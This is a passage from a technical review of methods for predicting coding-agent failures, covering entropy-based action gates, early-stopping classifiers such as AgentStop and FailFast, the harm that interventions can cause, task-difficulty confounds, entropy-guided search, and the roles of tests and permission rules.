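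Scoring reasoning and actions separately helps because failure is linked to higher entropy in the reasoning but lower entropy in the action. In 500 of the recorded runs, the small model's entropy was higher in the reasoning before failing actions than before successful ones, but lower in the failing actions themselves. Averaging the two scores partly cancels the signal, and an alarm triggered by high entropy in the action would tend to flag successful actions instead of failing ones.

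The small model was useful only after training on agents' runs. When trained on Qwen's runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which exposes no probabilities. Training on Claude's runs raised this to 0.76.

### Fewer errors, fewer solved tasks

Grotov and Malykh then used the score as a gate. If the score predicted that an action would fail, the gate blocked the action and prompted the agent to plan again. They tested the gate on SWE-bench Verified and on DA-Code, a benchmark of data-science tasks.

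| | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that failed, without and with the gate | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Change in tokens per task | −14% | −19% |
| Tasks solved, without and with the gate | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |
| Recall (failing actions blocked) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| False-veto rate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the gate reduced execution errors, but the share of tasks the agent solved fell by five percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run. With 500 tasks and independent runs, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points, so the drop may not be real. Still, the results provide no evidence that the gate helps the agent solve more tasks.

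The score predicts whether an action runs, not whether the task succeeds. Grotov and Malykh counted an action as successful if it returned exit code 0, which usually means a command finished without an error. Saving a faulty patch returns 0 and so counts as a success. Running a test that exposes the fault normally returns another code, so it counts as a failure even though the agent needs to see that result. The gate may therefore have blocked some useful tests, which could help explain the drop in solved tasks.

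### How often an alarm is right

The share of correct alarms depends on how often failures happen. If p is the failure rate,

share of correct alarms = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate).

The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate is the share of working actions that the gate blocks. Grotov and Malykh give no formula for their false-veto rate and describe false vetoes only as "blocking code that would succeed", so their figure of 0.14 could instead mean that 14% of all vetoes were wrong and 86% were correct.

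Their AUROC favours the first meaning. Blocking 72% of failing actions and 14% of working ones implies an AUROC of at least 0.79 for a curve of the usual shape, close to the reported 0.77. The other meaning would imply at least 0.84. With the first meaning, the share of correct alarms changes as follows:

| Actions that fail | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 21% | 58% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 2% | 9.5% |

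Most of the gate's alarms are correct on SWE-bench Verified, but about nine in ten would be false on an agent whose actions fail 2% of the time. For half the alarms to be correct at that failure rate, the gate's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 14% to about 1.5%. A team that keeps the same gate after upgrading to a more reliable agent should therefore expect a larger share of false alarms, even if the gate's AUROC stays the same.

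False alarms also accumulate over a run. Grotov and Malykh's training runs averaged 33 tool calls. If 26 of those would have worked, a 14% false-alarm rate would cause between three and four mistaken interruptions per run on average. If false alarms were independent, about one run in 50 would have none.

The gate's results also suggest that new plans often failed. Blocking 72% of failing actions and 14% of working ones would leave about 6 failures per 100 planned actions, yet the error rate with the gate was 15%. If each blocked action led to one replacement, about 35% of the replacements must have failed, compared with 21% of ordinary actions. The agent may have been stuck for reasons that a new plan didn't fix. The same calculation for DA-Code gives a replacement failure rate of about 7%, so replanning seems to work much better on some tasks than others.

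### When an accurate warning makes an agent worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to predict failure from agents' steps. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, far above most of the entropy results. When the monitor predicted failure, the researchers either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context.

On HotpotQA, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7 lost at most about four points. The accuracy of the monitor couldn't explain such a large difference, so Vasudev and colleagues separated the benefit of an intervention from its harm:

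change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Intervening helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on the household tasks in ALFWorld, the agent failed on 89% of tasks (p). The intervention rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and derailed 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At these values of r and d, intervening helps only if the agent fails on more than 82% of its tasks. The formula predicts that the intervention would raise the pilot agent's success rate by about 4.5 points. In the full test, adding warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 points. For an agent with the same r and d that failed on 70% of its tasks, the formula predicts a drop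 of 8.4 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before deployment. This takes far fewer resources than discovering the harm later, but the estimate of d can be rough when an agent rarely succeeds, because it is then based on only a few successful runs.

### Stopping a run to save energy or tokens

Stopping a run early can save money even if it doesn't increase the number of solved tasks. Pham and colleagues built AgentStop for agents running on laptops, where a failed coding task could use about 3% of a full battery. At a chosen step, a classifier decides whether the run should continue, based on the ten lowest token probabilities from each step so far, the length of each step, and how much neighbouring steps overlap.

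On SWE-bench Verified, the AgentStop classifier predicted success with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 during the first ten steps. Pham and colleagues calculated from recorded runs that using it to stop runs at step five could have cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% while losing less than 5% of the successful runs. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved only 18.8% of the tasks, so there were many failing runs to stop. In a separate test on web questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the classifier did no better than guessing.

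AgentStop is one of the closest tests of whether a coding agent's own token probabilities can predict its failures early. But it also uses length and repetition, and a later comparison suggests that these may account for much of its performance.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentStop to check every step and compared it with a rule based only on the number of steps. They also trained their own monitor, FailFast, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps as text. They trained it on the outcomes of past runs and on how many of the required tests the code passed along the way. The table shows results for an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified.

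| Successful runs stopped (target) | Method | Failing runs stopped | Correct alarms | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | FailFast | 30.5% | 76.1% | 20.4% |
| 5% | AgentStop | 21.0% | 68.6% | 12.5% |
| 5% | Number of steps | 19.8% | 67.3% | 11.4% |
| 25% | FailFast | 68.3% | 58.8% | 49.0% |
| 25% | AgentStop | 54.5% | 52.3% | 37.2% |
| 25% | Number of steps | 50.9% | 51.8% | 33.7% |

AgentStop caught only slightly more failures than counting steps did, with an advantage of 0 to 6.5 percentage points across all three open models and five alarm settings. Visible text was more informative than token probabilities in most comparisons. FailFast also worked on Gemini 3 Flash, where token probabilities were not available to AgentStop.

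Wang and colleagues then used FailFast's alarms to restart failing runs. Letting the new run inspect and reuse the old run's code edits raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8% and increased token use by 43.8%. Restarting without the edits raised the share to only 66.8%. The alarms were the same in both cases, so most of the gain depended on access to the earlier edits.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

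A monitor can achieve a high AUROC by identifying hard tasks, even if it can't predict which attempts at a task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent solved the first in nine runs out of ten and the second in one run out of ten. A score that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task.

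The same effect dominates large benchmarks, where more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute an ordinary AUROC compare runs of different tasks or different models. On one dataset, a score based on past failure rates reached an AUROC of 0.945 without using any data from the current run.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, and probes on hidden states averaged about 0.51 during the first ten turns. Mammen and colleagues' action probe scored much higher on finished runs, but its score combines runs from different tasks, so part of it may reflect task difficulty.

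Predictions were better later in the run and for weaker agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC within a task ranged from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. One monitor's score was 0.566 when readings were taken after a fixed number of turns, but taking them at a fraction of the run, such as 25%, inflated it to 0.630.

Stopping unpromising runs early would have required a much better monitor. In replays of recorded runs with a fixed token budget, it increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Information about task difficulty was already useful, though. With a budget of two million tokens, one agent solved 162 tasks when tasks were selected partly by another model's success rates, compared with 53 when it took them in turn.

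Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reached a similar conclusion from 147,002 coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors, including a version of FailFast (AUROC 0.50, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.51), separated good from bad attempts at the same task no better than chance. By that point in their main dataset, 88% of the runs still going had executed a test and 33% had edited code, so most agents had done more than read files.

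They also replayed the runs with limited token budgets and compared continuing each run with restarting it from scratch. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 settings. In two of the four main comparisons, restarting low-scoring runs beat restarting the same number of runs at random, but almost all the gain came from which tasks the policy interrupted, not from choosing the worse attempts.

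These results conflict less with the gains in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' monitor waits at least 20 steps, learns from intermediate test results and keeps the old edits. Srinivasan and colleagues used a simpler version at a fixed early point and discarded the edits. Wang and colleagues also gained almost nothing when they restarted without the edits. Neither team measured how well the agent's token entropy separates attempts at the same coding task, so that question remains open.

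### Using entropy to direct a search

Entropy can also help decide where to use extra computation, which makes false alarms less harmful. In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) calculated the entropy of a coding agent's choice between tools, such as those for reading a file, editing it or running a command. Entropy was low at most steps and high at a few.

At an uncertain step, the system samples four possible actions, and a second model scores them. The system uses these scores and the agent's probabilities to decide which paths to continue. If entropy flags a harmless step, the system draws a few unnecessary samples.

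The search produces several finished patches. Another agent then combines the tests written during the runs into one suite and removes patches that do badly on it. Three models vote on the rest. With eight candidate patches, the full method raised Kimi-K2-Instruct's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 63.2% to 72.2%. The table shows the two stages separately.

| Way of producing eight patches | Earlier selection methods | Combined tests and voting |
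|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Entropy-guided search | 70.0% | 72.2% |

The guided search added 3.6 to 4.6 points, and the new selection stage added 1.2 to 2.2. Part of the total gain came from making more attempts. On average, the search used 28% fewer tokens than repeated sampling, but more than a single run. GLM-4.6's results varied somewhat, from 73.8% of tasks solved with four patches to 72.0% with six and 74.6% with eight.

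Entropy's own contribution is uncertain because the guided search also relied on the second model's scores. A comparison that used the same model at randomly chosen steps would show whether choosing steps by entropy works better than choosing them at random. Tool entropy can also miss errors in how an agent uses a tool, because an agent can be certain that it should edit a file and still edit the wrong function.

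*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* (Almeida, Dasari and colleagues) used a similar approach with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The system estimates uncertainty from signals available through commercial interfaces and resamples uncertain steps. It raised the success rate on first attempts by up to 15.6 percentage points but took 1.2 to 3.0 times as long. Resampling can help even without an uncertainty score, so this result also needs a comparison with resampling the same number of randomly chosen steps.

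### Evidence from live use

All of these experiments used benchmark tasks. AgentStop's savings and the results of both studies of attempts at the same task come from recorded runs. Grotov and Malykh describe their gate as a deployment in the main text but as a simulation in the appendix. None of this work is a production survey, a field study of developers or an incident report, so it provides no field evidence that an entropy alarm catches failures in a company's own agents.

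A team could collect that evidence with little risk by recording entropy without acting on it. After a few months, it could compare the readings with failed tests, rejected patches and changes that developers later had to undo. This would also give the team its own failure rate, which it needs to estimate how many alarms would be correct.

### Tests, review and permissions

Tests provide more direct evidence than entropy because they check what the code does, but an agent's own tests can miss the same problem that its patch does. In Mao and colleagues' study, Kimi-K2-Instruct tested its own patch in 440 of 500 runs, and 157 of those patches were still wrong. Self-testing was therefore only weak evidence of success, since 64% of the self-tested patches were correct, compared with about 55% of the others (inferred from the overall success rate).

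Running tests first can also make an entropy alarm less useful. Suppose 30 of 100 patches are faulty, and the alarm flags half of them and 20% of the good ones. It flags 29 patches, of which 15 are faulty. If a test suite has already removed 24 faulty patches and no good ones, the alarm, at the same rates, flags 17 of the remaining 76, of which only 3 are faulty.

The alarm could still help a reviewer with limited time, because 17 patches chosen at random would contain only one or two faulty ones. But the example assumes the alarm works equally well on faults that tests miss, which may not be true.

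Automated review can also separate good from bad patches for the same task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) evaluates a method that scores finished patches against criteria based on the repository, without running the code. Across 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks with both good and bad patches, its average AUROC within a task was 0.826. The early monitors did much worse, but they had no finished patch to score. The patches came from different coding systems, so this result may partly reflect which systems write better code. For patches that differed from the reference solution, the AUROC was 0.763.

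Permission rules don't require predicting which actions will fail. If an agent must ask before changing a production database, the rule stops every such change, including those the model proposes with almost no entropy. It also interrupts harmless changes, and someone still has to recognise the bad ones. For actions that are rare and hard to undo, a permission rule may work better than an alarm that interrupts ordinary steps several times per run and can still miss a damaging command.
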